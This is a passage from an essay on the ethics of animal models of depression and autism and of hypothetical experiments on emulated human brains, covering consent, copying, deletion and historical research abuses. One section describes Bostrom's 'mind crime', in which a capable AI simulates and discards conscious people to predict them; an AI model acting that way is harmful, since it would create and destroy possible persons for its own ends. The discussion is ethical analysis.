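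Governments have restricted the swim test more than the stress procedure. Australia's main medical research funder said in 2023 that scientists should not use the test as a model of depression, and New South Wales banned it by law in 2024. That year, the British government accepted similar advice from its expert committee and said it intended to end the test altogether. These decisions were based on both the test's weak scientific value and the animals' distress.

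### A rat model of autism

Valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, makes autism more likely in children whose mothers take it during pregnancy. Researchers therefore inject pregnant rats with a large dose around the time the pups' neural tubes close. The offspring tend to spend less time with unfamiliar rats and more time on repetitive behaviour.

Henry Markram, who later founded the Human Brain Project, used these rats to develop a theory of autism with Kamila Markram and Tania Rinaldi. They found that small circuits in the rats' brains were unusually reactive and that the animals formed stronger, longer-lasting fear memories. They proposed that autistic people withdraw because they experience the world too intensely. Many autistic people recognise something of themselves in this description, but that is weak evidence that the rats have the same condition.

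One reason for doubt is the dose, which is often around 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. That is many times what a patient takes in a day, and it can also deform the pups' tails. Valproate also accounts for only a small fraction of autism cases. The statistical analysis has often been poor too. Stanley Lazic and Laurent Essioux found in 2013 that only 9% of the valproate studies they reviewed had analysed litters correctly. Pups born to the same injected mother are not independent, so treating each one as a separate test of the drug makes chance results look convincing.

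A more basic problem is that rats have no language and learn about one another largely by smell. A rat that avoids a stranger might be anxious, or might have a poor sense of smell. The usual tests also pair a treated rat with an untreated one, so they cannot distinguish a lack of social interest from a mismatch between the two animals. The drug bumetanide shows the risk of relying on such models. When given to mothers shortly before birth, it made the brains and behaviour of valproate-exposed pups look more typical, but it failed in the two large trials with autistic children.

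### Virtual mice and virtual painkillers

A virtual lab animal is an emulated animal that researchers use in place of a living one. In *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) writes that a perfect emulation would be "the ideal lab animal", but he asks whether an experiment too painful for a living animal might also be too painful for its emulation. In his 2014 paper, which Live Science quotes, he wrote that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail".

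This could be a claim about the person or about the mouse. Someone who enjoys making a realistic mouse squeal has a cruel impulse whether or not the mouse feels anything. But a scientist testing a painkiller may have no such impulse, so it matters a great deal whether the mouse is sentient. Sandberg's principle of assuming the most applies here too, unless there is evidence that the emulation is not conscious. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he suggests that internal electrical activity quite unlike the real animal's would be such evidence. A mouse emulation with such different activity would probably be ethically safe to experiment on, but it would also be a bad model of a mouse.

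Sandberg thinks the virtual painkillers he recommends could work far better than real ones. Real drugs have to travel through the blood, often relieve only part of the pain and have side effects. In an emulation, a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Researchers could then study, for example, how an emulated mouse heals a broken leg without making it suffer from the injury.

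However, as Ars Technica notes, this assumes that pain is an animal's only source of suffering. A mouse in the forced swim test is probably frightened and exhausted rather than in pain, so a painkiller would do little for it. Removing the fear as well might change how long it swam, and the result would no longer show what an ordinary mouse does. The problem is worse in chronic mild stress experiments, because researchers measure the loss of pleasure itself. An emulated rat that could not lose pleasure would keep drinking sugar water and would be useless for testing antidepressants. Even memory studies may have this problem, since many of them train animals with electric shocks.

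Replacing living animals with emulations would not make the old tests more informative either. An accurately emulated mouse would float just as a living one does, and scientists would still disagree about whether it was in despair. Every doubt about a valproate-exposed rat would also apply to its emulation. Researchers could at least look inside the emulated brain for activity linked to distress, without needing a new animal each time.

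Sandberg points out, in Gizmodo's account of his talk, that scientists will probably have to test on living animals to make virtual ones accurate. After that, one well-made emulation might replace thousands of mice. If emulated mice are sentient, though, the ease of copying them could lead laboratories to run many more painful experiments than they did with living animals.

### Which limits carry over to emulated humans

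The limit on severity is the most important one to keep. If each of the ten women who reacted in the 1997 study had felt low for two whole days, the study would have caused 20 days of symptoms. A thousand month-long runs of a depressed emulation would cause 30,000. Researchers who kept to the smaller scale could still briefly lower an emulation's mood and trace which synapses changed, but they could not find out why antidepressants take weeks to work, which is one of the best scientific reasons for emulating a patient.

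An emulation of a severely depressed donor would be ill because the laboratory chose to start it in that state. The laboratory might point to ordinary drug trials, which follow depressed patients for weeks, but those patients were ill before the trial began, and doctors are trying to make them better.

Researchers also know roughly how severe the effects of tryptophan depletion will be, because Van der Does could draw on more than 60 studies with well over 600 people. They would have no such record for the first human emulation. An error in the model's serotonin system might make a mild challenge unbearable, so researchers would have to begin with very small changes and stop if symptoms reached an agreed score.

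Reversibility needs more care with an emulation, even though restoring a saved copy looks like a perfect way to undo harm. The women in the depletion study recovered and could report that they had. To meet the same standard, a laboratory would have to keep the affected copy running until it felt better, then check on it months later. Replacing it with an earlier copy would hide any lasting damage, leaving the gap in the evidence that Capron complained about.

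The right to stop an experiment also carries over to emulations, whether or not they could validly consent to it. A living volunteer can walk out, but an emulation would depend on someone else to end the experiment, and it could run too fast for anyone to do so in time. Ars Technica mentions that software brains might run a million times faster than biological ones. At that speed, a two-week depression would last about 1.2 seconds for the person watching. The emulation would need a control that worked at its own speed, and the software would need to stop automatically if the emulation became too hopeless to use the control.

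Researchers should also induce symptoms in an emulated person only when they have no better alternative. The commission wanted them to exclude people with mental disorders from any study that could use other people, and an emulated person deserves at least as much protection. Fifteen consenting women took an amino acid drink in a study that tested whether lowering tryptophan could bring back symptoms of depression, and they were enough to test it. Saving money would be no excuse for repeating that experiment on an emulated patient.

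Some of Rosenstein's reassurances would not apply to emulations. He thought that a person's 750th panic attack was usually less distressing than their first, but an emulation reset after every attack would never get used to the induced attacks. He also described participants who were relieved to learn that their panic had a physical trigger, and a woman whose response to hormones helped her gynaecologist choose a contraceptive. A copy deleted after the experiment would get no such benefit, nor would a donor whose brain the scan destroyed.

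Animal research is a poor guide to what researchers may do to an emulated human. Its rules generally let scientists kill healthy animals at the end of a study and weigh an animal's suffering against benefits to people. If an emulated human is a person, researchers may not do either, even if the software closely resembles a virtual mouse's. Studies of living volunteers are a better guide, but volunteers have homes, families and doctors outside the laboratory, while an emulation created for a single experiment might have nowhere else to go.

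## Consent, copying and deletion in an experiment on an emulated patient

Suppose that a woman called Ruth, who has never been depressed, is dying of a disease that has not harmed her brain. She agrees to let a laboratory scan her brain after her death and use emulations of her to compare treatments for depression. Waiting until she has died avoids one problem, because present scanning methods would kill a living donor, which Live Science likens to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The trial then goes like this:

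1. The laboratory starts one emulation of Ruth, checks that it remembers and behaves as she did, and saves its state.
2. Researchers start 1,000 copies from the saved state and run them at 100 times normal speed.
3. They raise cortisol and disturb sleep in the simulated bodies until each copy is moderately depressed on a clinician's rating scale.
4. They leave 250 copies untreated and give each of three treatments to 250 others.
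5. After 30 days they record the results and delete all the copies.

In 30 days at that speed, each copy lives through 3,000 days, a little over eight years. Together, the copies live through 1,000 × 100 × 30 = 3 million days, or about 8,200 years, and if no treatment worked, they would be depressed for nearly all of that time. An ordinary antidepressant trial might last eight weeks, which a copy would live through in about 13 hours, so researchers who wanted only an eight-week comparison could stop on the first day.

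A thousand copies of Ruth are also a poor substitute for a thousand patients. They would show precisely how each treatment affects her, but a drug that cured all of them might do nothing for anyone else.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a similar case in which a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then trains and tests it until its goals reliably suit humans. They list ten wrongs that the company would probably commit, including creating Emma for its own purposes, deceiving it, making it suffer and destroying many versions of it. Emma's makers use suffering as a tool and might in principle find a gentler one, whereas the researchers in Ruth's trial want to study the suffering itself.

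Bradley and Saad think nobody could reasonably give less than a 1% chance that Emma has interests as weighty as a human's. One per cent of 3 million days is 30,000 days, or 82 years. They note that society would not let an airline impose that level of risk on its passengers. The 1% floor is a judgement, and a confident follower of Searle would reject it, but anyone less confident needs to know what the copies could agree to.

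### Whose consent counts

Ruth can consent to the scan because the brain is hers. The depression will happen to someone who does not yet exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that person will be Ruth. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* cites a survey that asked philosophers about an imaginary teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a replica elsewhere. 40.1% said the traveller dies and 35.2% said the traveller survives. Of the 22 practitioners in the paper's own survey, 16 at least leaned towards thinking emulation would be genuine revival, though people who preserve brains for future revival have a reason to hope so.

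The laboratory does not have to settle this dispute, because it needs the emulation's own agreement either way. If the emulation is a new person, Ruth had no right to volunteer another adult. If it is Ruth, it can change its mind, as any living volunteer can. The researchers therefore cannot use Ruth's signature to override the emulation's refusal. Her signature still matters, because it would be wrong to use her brain against her wishes.

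Chomanski points out that an emulation cannot accept or refuse its own creation, so its makers make it dependent without its consent. Adults often trust other people with their lives, for instance when they board a plane, but they choose to. He asks readers to imagine a device hidden in someone's body that lets whoever controls it change that person's mood and personality, or kill them, by pressing a button. He thinks creating a child with such a device inside it could be acceptable in a world where everyone always acted justly, but would be clearly wrong in a world of sadists. One of his examples is using the button to turn a cheerful person into a depressed one, and the protocol of Ruth's trial includes making such a change.

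Agreement means little unless the emulation has a tolerable alternative. If refusing leads to deletion, its consent means no more than a prisoner's. Before asking, the laboratory would have to promise to keep the emulation running in decent conditions whatever it answered.

Researchers must also accept an emulation's first answer. If it refused, they could restart it from its saved state and ask again under more favorable conditions, and it would not remember refusing. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of producing a "yes", ten attempts would produce at least one 89% of the time, and the consent form would not show the earlier refusals.

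Researchers could cheat more directly by editing the emulation until it wants to take part. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft designed to long for its own destruction in the Sun. They doubt that such cases would excuse much in an emulation, partly because its makers cannot simply install its values at the start. Changing those values would itself require consent, so the researchers would first need an agreement they had not engineered. Bradley and Saad also want stronger proof of consent when a procedure harms one person to benefit others, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

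Researchers must also decide what to tell the copies. They can hide which treatment each copy receives without deceiving it, because volunteers in ordinary trials agree not to know. But a copy that knows it is one of a thousand in a laboratory might despair for that reason alone, so the researchers might get cleaner results by letting every copy believe that it was Ruth, at home and alive. This deception would make any earlier consent nearly worthless, because a copy that does not know it is in a trial cannot choose to leave. Bradley and Saad think Emma cannot give informed consent because its makers have to deceive it so thoroughly. A depression trial could avoid such deception, though its results would be somewhat less reliable.

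Suppose the first emulation knows everything about the experiment and agrees to it. After copying, each of the thousand copies remembers agreeing, much as a patient waking from surgery remembers signing the form, so it would be odd to say that none of them has consented. But one copy then learns that it is number 614, depressed and getting worse, which gives it a reason to object that the first emulation did not have before the copying. The earlier agreement permits the researchers to begin the experiment on that copy, but not to continue after it tells them to stop.

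### Withdrawing while depressed

People with depression can often still make decisions. In the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum published in 1995, about a quarter of patients in hospital with depression did poorly on at least one measure of decision-making, compared with about half of those with schizophrenia. Appelbaum and colleagues later tested 26 female outpatients with depression in a research study and found little impairment.

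Such tests may miss indifference to risk. The bioethicist Carl Elliott argued in 1997 that severely depressed people can fully understand a risk and not care what happens to them. A copy in that state might agree to anything, so researchers should never let its consent extend the limits that the emulation set while it was well, such as a maximum score or number of weeks. If the copy refuses, they should end the experiment for that copy, whatever its reasons.

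A depressed copy might also ask the researchers to delete it. Since they caused the hopelessness behind the request, they should first relieve that hopelessness and then ask the copy whether it still wants to be deleted.

At 100 times normal speed, a copy that asked to stop could experience a 33-day wait for an answer while a supervisor slept for eight hours. Running the copies at normal speed while they are depressed would cut that wait to eight hours, but an eight-week comparison would then take eight weeks, as it does with living patients.

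If one copy of Ruth finds the depression unbearable, that is also evidence about how the other 999 feel, because they have the same temperament and past. By contrast, researchers learn little about how other volunteers feel when one living person drops out of a trial. Copies that haven't asked to stop may be too depressed to do so. A careful laboratory would therefore pause all the copies after the first few withdrawals.

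### Whether a thousand copies suffer a thousand times over

One way to shrink the figure of 8,200 years is to deny that a repeated experience counts again. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent imagines emulating the same life of a woman called Alice *N* times, with identical surroundings and identical chance events, or emulating *N* different people once each. He calls the view that the *N* Alices are worth no more than one "replication futility". The weaker view, that they are worth less than *N* different people, is "replication inferiority". One argument for futility goes roughly like this:

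1. What someone experiences depends only on how information is processed, and not on the machine that processes it.
2. Identical runs process information in the same way.
3. So there may be only one set of experiences, however many machines produce it.

Kent adds that even counting the runs is hard, because someone could imagine every wire in the computer split lengthwise and describe one run as several runs side by side.

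Nick Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion in *Quantity of Experience* (2006). If the universe is infinite, every possible state of agony probably already exists in some brain. If identical experiences counted only once, torturing somebody would then add no suffering to the universe. Bostrom finds this absurd and concludes that two brains in the same state have two experiences. He accepts the strange consequence that some machines with partly duplicated circuits would have a fractional number of experiences.

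Bostrom's view seems safer for Ruth's trial, because Kent writes only about good lives and his reasons apply poorly to suffering. He feels that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less interesting than one with a billion different people, but variety doesn't make suffering any better. He also suggests that it may be unjust to give Alice *N* lives when *N* people could have had one each. With harms, the same concern for fairness counts against copying, because if all the copies are Ruth, the trial gives one woman a thousand illnesses.

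The dispute also bears less on the trial than it first appears, because identical runs are not worth making for science. Kent's Alices are identical because they receive the same chance events, and 250 identical runs of an untreated copy would all give the same result. Researchers have to let the copies vary to separate a drug's effect from luck.

Kent argues that if an identical life adds nothing, a life that differs only by an occasional odd shade of red adds almost nothing. Ruth's copies would start out that similar but diverge over the eight years. One might recover in the first spring while another in the same treatment group never recovered. Kent has no formula for how similar two lives must be before they stop counting separately. He also warns that applying such a measure to living people could become a way of dehumanising some of them.

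The choice between these ways of counting makes an enormous difference to the total:

| What counts as a separate life | Days of depression if no treatment works | In years | Expected days at a 1% chance of personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the copies together | 3,000 | 8.2 | 30 |
| Each of the four groups | 12,000 | 33 | 120 |
| Each copy | 3,000,000 | 8,200 | 30,000 |

If the copies are persons, even the lowest count leaves more than eight years of depression to justify.

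### Backups, erased memories and volunteers

If a laboratory deleted the copies in Ruth's trial, it could restore the emulation from the state it saved beforehand, but eight years of memories would be lost. Sandberg calls losing only the memories since the last backup a partial death. That sounds bearable when the backup is from yesterday, but much less so after eight years, so being able to restore the emulation doesn't seem enough to show that deleting the copies harms nobody.

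Supporters of emulation disagree about deleting a copy that has branched off. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* contrasts Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley, who think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person who can die, with Kenneth Hayworth, who thinks identity consists mainly of memories. On his view, deleting a branch can be acceptable as long as the memories persist. That could excuse deleting a copy a minute after it started, but not deleting a copy of Ruth at the end of the trial, when each copy has memories that exist nowhere else. Saving more backups during the trial would not help much. As Bradley and Saad observe, that would reduce wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation, and somebody would still have to ensure that nobody destroyed the backups later.

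Erasing all of a copy's memories since the trial began is equivalent to deleting the copy and starting the backup, though it sounds gentler. The laboratory could instead erase only the memory of being ill, which might spare the copy from reliving it, and some copies might ask for this.

Erasing an emulated patient or its memories would not undo the illness it had suffered. A reader asked AskPhilosophers (2011), a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, whether an animal needs a painkiller if researchers kill it straight after a painful procedure, before it can remember the pain. The reader added that every animal dies eventually, so by the same reasoning perhaps none would ever need one. The philosopher Thomas Pogge replied by questioning the assumption that pain is bad only because the sufferer will remember it. Doctors do not act on that assumption, since they give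 painkillers to the many sedated patients who will remember nothing of a procedure.

The laboratory's best defence is probably that its subject volunteered. Scientists have often experimented on themselves. In 1929 Werner Forssmann pushed a catheter through a vein in his arm towards his heart, and in 1984 Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that they inflame the stomach. Both later won Nobel Prizes. Live Science calls it an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment if it expects a backup to replace the copy that suffers. Current standards for self-experiment would forbid this because some things are held to be never acceptable for science, but Sandberg notes that ideas of acceptable suffering and risk have changed.

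Marshall himself became ill after drinking the bacteria. An emulation that volunteers before being copied, by contrast, may find the decision easy because it half expects to be the version that stays well. A fairer test is whether it would agree if it were certain to wake up as the worst-off copy, untreated for eight years. Ruth chose without ever having been depressed, and her emulation would have no more experience of depression to draw on. Someone who had recovered from a depressive episode would be a much better-informed volunteer.

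### After the results are in

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, requires sponsors to arrange before a trial for participants to receive any beneficial treatment they still need afterwards. By that standard, the researchers should give the best of the three treatments to every copy that is still depressed, including the untreated ones. They would have unusually good evidence about which treatment works for Ruth.

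If a laboratory successfully treats a thousand copies of an emulated patient, it could have a thousand healthy people who need somewhere to live. Schwitzgebel and Garza write in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that anyone with godlike powers over a simulated being would also have "the obligations of a god".

Meeting those obligations might cost less than it seems. Each day of a copy's life takes roughly the same amount of computing at any speed, so giving every copy another 40 years would take about five times as much computing as the trial did. At the trial's speed those 40 years would pass in under five months, but the copies could hardly hold a conversation with anyone outside. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can take part in ordinary society. Running the copies at normal speed would need a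 hundredth of the hardware, but for 40 years. A laboratory should secure the money for this before it starts the first copy.

Storage is better than deletion because somebody can restart a stored copy. A paused copy does not suffer while it waits, although the people it remembers grow old. But storage amounts to deletion if nobody ever restarts the copy, so the laboratory should set a restart date and reserve the money for it. According to Chomanski, a being is less vulnerable when several independent parties can supply what it needs. Stored copies would depend less on the laboratory if an outside custodian had its own copy of the files and its own computers.

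Deletion seems acceptable only when a copy has recovered, understands the alternatives and still asks for it. Cision's *Can software suffer?* lists, among Sandberg's unanswered questions, what happens if someone "kills" one version of an emulation and leaves others running. If a copy has lived apart from the others for eight years, their survival would probably comfort it about as much as a twin's survival would comfort a dying person.

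The laboratory also could not make up for the depression by giving the patient a long and happy life afterwards. Bradley and Saad cite Eric Schwitzgebel's example that he could not justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. They add that a reward for one copy cannot make up for a wrong to another. Decades of pleasant life for the surviving copies would therefore not compensate a copy that the laboratory had already deleted.

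### Editing an autistic copy

In another hypothetical case, the donor is Daniel, an autistic man who finds everyday noise painful, prefers blunt speech and has studied mosses for twenty years. Researchers edit a copy of him until clinicians would no longer diagnose autism. Nobody knows which connections they would have to change, or whether such a change is possible in an adult brain.

The obvious way to judge whether treatment of Ruth's copies has succeeded is to check whether a treated copy resembles Ruth as she was before the illness. Daniel has always been autistic, so researchers who edit his copy would have to invent the non-autistic Daniel it is supposed to resemble.

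If survival depends on psychological continuity, as Derek Parfit argued, the size of the edit matters most. Making noise less painful would leave Daniel's memories, friendships and values as they were, and he might well call it a relief. Changing what holds his attention, how he understands other people and what he enjoys would leave his memories intact, but much of who he was would not survive.

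In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found some evidence of how such changes look to others when they surveyed relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. Families of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often alters moral behaviour, were more likely than families of Alzheimer's patients to feel that the patient had become a different person. By that measure, an edited Daniel who was as honest and kind as before might still seem like Daniel to his sister, though Daniel himself might care more about keeping his interest in mosses.

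Even if the edited copy said that it felt like itself and was glad of the change, this would not settle much, because the edit would have shaped that answer. Bradley and Saad describe the same problem with Emma, whose makers adjust its values until those values feel authentic to it.

What the researchers do with the unedited copy matters just as much. If they keep it running, nobody has died, but they have not treated Daniel, who is still autistic. They have created a second man who has his memories and is not autistic. If they overwrite the unedited copy, and the edit is large enough to make a new person, they have killed Daniel. An edit can therefore count as treatment only if it is small enough for him to survive it.

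Editing Daniel would be easiest to justify calling treatment if he chose a series of small edits himself, trying each one before deciding on the next. Even then, after a year with an edit he might not want to reverse it, and restoring the earlier copy would erase that year. Letting the researchers choose for him would be worse. Bradley and Saad argue that deciding which of a person's abilities to weaken and which to strengthen violates that person's autonomy, even if the gains are meant to make up for the losses. Choosing an edit for him that improved his small talk but weakened his eye for mosses would be an example.

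### The strictest and the most permissive verdict

The strictest defensible verdict is that nobody should run Ruth's trial in any form, because creating its subjects would already be wrong. The laboratory would create people for its own purposes, knowing that it would hurt them, and none of them could agree beforehand. Bradley and Saad see a strong presumption against creating emulations for treatment like Emma's, though they do not claim that it could never be done ethically. They are also suspicious of the two defences a laboratory would be most likely to offer, which are that the research benefits others and that a less careful rival might do it first. People have often justified atrocities against outsiders by the benefits to their own group, and if every laboratory goes ahead because it fears its rivals, the laboratories create the race themselves.

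Under this verdict, patients might wait longer for a treatment that only emulation could find. The most permissive verdict that still takes the copies seriously as possible persons would allow a much smaller trial. The donor would be someone who had recovered from depression. The emulation would agree with full knowledge, and the laboratory would guarantee it a decent life if it refused. Forty copies would each spend eight weeks in the trial, for a total of about six years instead of 8,200 years. Any copy could stop at any time. The researchers would treat all the copies afterwards, and would delete a copy only if it asked to be deleted after recovering.

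Neither verdict permits the trial Ruth signed up for. Even in the smaller trial, someone would have to be depressed for eight weeks for other people's benefit, whereas the women in the 1997 tryptophan study mostly had symptoms for hours. A well-informed adult can perhaps accept that, as some people accept the risks of giving a kidney to a stranger. But a kidney donor who says no can go home, while an emulation that says no has somewhere to go only if the laboratory has built and paid for the life it promised.

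## How such research could be misused

Someone could misuse research on emulated patients by abusing the emulations or by using the findings to harm other people. Only the first depends on whether emulations can be wronged. Someone could use a discovery about how hopelessness arises in the brain to hurt living people even if the emulation that led to it had never felt anything. Stopping an experiment would end the abuse of its subjects but would not prevent the misuse of findings that others have already read.

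### Cameron's patients in Montreal

No emulated human brain exists yet, so the best evidence about who might abuse one comes from doctors who abused living patients. One of them, Ewen Cameron, directed the Allan Memorial Institute, a psychiatric hospital in Montreal, and did not seem dangerous. The Canadian Encyclopedia describes him as a respected psychiatrist known for being humane, whose hospital was the first to adopt an "open door" policy that let patients leave if they chose. Hundreds of people came to him hoping to be cured of depression or schizophrenia, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities.

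Cameron thought he could cure schizophrenia by erasing a patient's memories and rebuilding the personality with recorded messages. CJME, a Canadian radio station, reports that the messages were repeated 250,000 to 500,000 times. Early in 1957 he applied for a grant from a research society that was a front for the CIA. Rauh and Turner, lawyers who took the CIA to court in the 1980s, quote the application in *1957-1961, Canada*. It proposed intensive electric shocks, followed by about a week of repeated messages, 16 hours a day, in partial isolation.

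Lana Ponting was 16 when a judge sent her to the Allan for a month in 1958 because she was disobedient. In a BBC interview retold in Hürriyet's *Bu kapıdan içeri girdiğinde çocuk denecek yaştaydı*, she said she heard the same recording hundreds of times: "You are a good girl, you are a bad girl." She did not know she was part of an experiment.

Ponting is now one of two lead plaintiffs in a class action against the hospital, McGill University and the Canadian government. Quebec's Superior Court authorised it in July 2025 (The Canadian Press, *MK-ULTRA mind control class action authorized by Quebec Superior Court*, 2025), and the province's Court of Appeal refused the hospital permission to appeal that November. The courts have not yet decided whether the claims are true and, according to Canadian Lawyer, have awarded no damages.

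According to the lawsuit, Cameron's experiments began in 1948, nine years before he applied to the CIA's front for funding. Secret money may have encouraged him, but it can't explain how he started. He had an ambitious theory and patients who depended on him, and evidently nobody with the power to stop him did so. The same conditions could easily arise in a laboratory with an emulated patient.

Emulation would also remove most of the obstacles Cameron faced. He needed weeks of shocks and drugs to destroy memories, but a laboratory could return an emulation to an earlier state in moments. His patients went home to relatives, some of whom are now suing. The CIA's programme became public in 1977 because a freedom of information request turned up a large number of documents, according to Psychiatric News' *When Ethical Lines Were Crossed in Service to the Nation*. An emulation might have no relatives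 who knew it was running, and the laboratory would control both the records and the emulation's memory of what happened. This seems the most likely way to misuse emulations, because it requires nothing beyond the experiment itself and the people who gain from it may sincerely believe they are helping patients.

### When refusal counts as a symptom

Another way to ignore people who object is to diagnose them as mentally ill. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet psychiatrists confined political dissidents in mental hospitals, often with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia". Andrei Snezhnevsky's school of psychiatry in Moscow defined this illness so broadly that wanting to change the country could count as a symptom, called "reformist delusions". General Pyotr Grigorenko, who campaigned for the rights of Crimean Tatars, spent about five years in psychiatric hospitals after his arrest in 1969.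 American psychiatrists who examined him a decade after the arrest found no mental illness.

Some of the Soviet psychiatrists who diagnosed dissidents as mentally ill were obeying the KGB. But Walter Reich, an American psychiatrist who studied these cases, thought others really had come to see dissent as a symptom, because they believed a sane Soviet citizen would hardly take such risks.

A laboratory could make the same mistake with an emulation that refused to continue. Scans and models will have faults that can change behaviour, so a researcher could record the refusal as an error, restore the last saved state and "repair" the cause. Unlike Grigorenko's doctors, the researcher might sometimes be right, which makes the abuse harder to spot and would give a laboratory with a deadline a convenient explanation for every objection. One safeguard would be to let a psychiatrist with no stake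 in the experiment talk to the emulation before anyone changed it.

### Stolen copies and laboratories abroad

Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that emulations could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never know about the theft.

The raw images of a human brain would be far too large to steal, but the finished model could be much smaller. If it stored ten bytes for each of a hundred trillion synapses, it would take up 1,000 terabytes and fit on fifty 20-terabyte hard drives. Running it would be hard, because the Fugaku supercomputer has not been able to simulate even a mouse's cortex in real time. At first, only governments and very large companies could do much with a stolen human emulation, but a thief could keep the file until computers improved.

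Researchers with legitimate access to an emulation could run experiments on it without its consent. A lawsuit in Nova Scotia alleged something similar about MRI scans. It centred on about 60 members of Pictou Landing First Nation, some of whom had agreed to scans for a research project in 2017. The lawsuit alleged that two doctors had secretly taken extra scans of their livers for a different study, according to Global News' *Settlement approved in N.S. First Nation class action over non-consensual MRI scans*. The doctors denied it, and the case ended in a $400,000 settlement before the allegations were tested in court. An extra MRI scan requires the person to be in the machine, but an extra experiment could be run on a copy of an emulation without the knowledge of the emulation that had given consent.

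Researchers have also gone abroad to do what they could not do at home. In the late 1940s, doctors from the US Public Health Service deliberately exposed about 1,300 people in Guatemala, including prisoners, soldiers and patients in a psychiatric hospital, to sexually transmitted infections. The surgeon general reportedly said they couldn't have done such an experiment in the United States. The experiments stayed almost unknown until the historian Susan Reverby found the records about sixty years later.

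Those doctors had to travel and find local partners. Laboratories could send an emulation abroad over a data link, and a single country that didn't oversee the research might attract laboratories from everywhere else. The host country and drug companies in a hurry would benefit. The main obstacle is the hardware, because a computer large enough to run many human emulations would need a lot of electricity and specialised chips, which are hard to hide. If computers became efficient enough to run an emulation in an ordinary office, that obstacle would disappear.

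### Simulating people to predict them

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a harm he calls "mind crime". A very capable AI might study human psychology by simulating people in great detail, observing how they react to various situations and then discarding them. If the simulations were conscious, the AI would have created and destroyed a huge number of people just to make predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested a safeguard in 2008, a test that would identify some programs as definitely not people and return "don't know" for the rest. Anyone could then safely run the programs in the first group, but nobody has produced such a test.

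People could do the same thing with emulations, and for good reasons. If scanning no longer destroyed the brain, a hospital could run copies of a severely depressed patient on each drug and count how many got worse before choosing one. The builders of virtual brain twins hope to do this with region-level models, where it should hurt nobody. With emulations, it would be an experiment on the copies that got worse. Even at one hour each, a million runs would add up to about 114 years of experience.

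Most predictions of people's behavior don't need an emulation. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions in each person's place. The model matched participants' answers about 85% as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. An advertiser or a political party would have little reason to pay for emulations when interviews work this well. An emulation might better predict how a particular person would react to something entirely new, which would interest intelligence agencies. But they could not use one to predict a living opponent as long as scanning kills the donor.

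### Using the findings on living people

Cameron's hospital also illustrates the second kind of misuse. The Maple's *The Dark History of Psychological Coercion at McGill* reports that findings from the Allan appear in CIA documents about interrogating "resistant sources". The CIA's 1963 interrogation manual does mention sensory deprivation experiments at McGill. The psychologist Donald Hebb ran the best-known of these, however, and he paid students to lie in isolation and let them quit whenever they liked. The students' consent protected them reasonably well, but it did not protect prisoners whom interrogators later isolated.

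The same would be true of an emulated volunteer. A laboratory testing antidepressants might first have to make a healthy emulation depressed, as the researchers in Ruth's trial do. It would keep careful notes on which methods caused the depression, and an interrogator might find those notes more useful than the treatment.

An interrogator may not need discoveries from this research. People have long known how to make prisoners despair, and Soviet hospitals did so with existing drugs. The CIA looked for reliable mind control for about twenty years and apparently never found it, so the brain may have no simple mechanism that controls obedience. A discovery made in an emulation could also be very hard to apply to a living brain. Researchers can change a single group of synapses in software, but an interrogator has only crude tools, such as drugs and electrical stimulation.

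The danger would grow if the research led to a drug or a form of stimulation that precisely targeted hope or resistance. Governments that imprison their critics would gain most, because such a method might leave no marks and look like medical treatment. Turning a finding in an emulation into a tool that works on people is therefore probably the step to watch, though patients are also waiting for it.

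### Screening out or normalising autistic people

Autism research has a history of this kind of misuse. The Viennese paediatrician Hans Asperger first described a group of children as "autistic psychopaths" in 1938, a few months after Nazi Germany annexed Austria. Later writers often said he had protected his patients from the Nazis. *Hans Asperger, National Socialism, and “race hygiene” in Nazi-era Vienna* (Czech, 2018) tested that account against personnel files, political assessments and 1,012 surviving case files from Asperger's ward.

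The account turned out to be wrong. Asperger never joined the Nazi party, but he publicly supported its policy of forced sterilisation and cooperated several times with the programme that killed disabled children. He authorised the transfer of three-year-old Herta Schreiber to the Am Spiegelgrund clinic, where she died two months later. He also helped screen more than 200 children in an institution near Vienna, many of whom were then sent to their deaths at the same clinic.

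The anthropologist Dean Falk has defended Asperger as "non-complicit". Czech replied in *Response to 'Non-complicit'* (2019) that Falk offers no relevant new evidence and mistranslates her sources. Several leading autism researchers accepted Czech's original findings, including Simon Baron-Cohen of Cambridge, who co-wrote *Did Hans Asperger actively assist the Nazi euthanasia program?* (2018).

Three years later, Baron-Cohen's own research raised fears of eugenics. His team launched Spectrum 10K in August 2021 to collect DNA from 10,000 autistic people and look for common genetic variants linked to autism and related health problems. Thousands of people signed up within a week, while others organised a boycott. The team paused recruitment less than three weeks after the launch. Britain's Health Research Authority reviewed the study and upheld its ethical approval the following year, according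 to The Transmitter's *Spectrum 10K gets green light from ethics agency*.

The team then paid for an independent consultation, which drew 531 responses, 358 of them from people who identified as autistic. Leneh Buckle, who is autistic and co-led the work, found no single view among them in *Spectrum 10K Consultation* (2023). One wanted their autism "gone or at least softened", and another called the research too dangerous to continue. Many worried less about the team than about whoever might use its results later. One said the concern was "what someone else might do with it".

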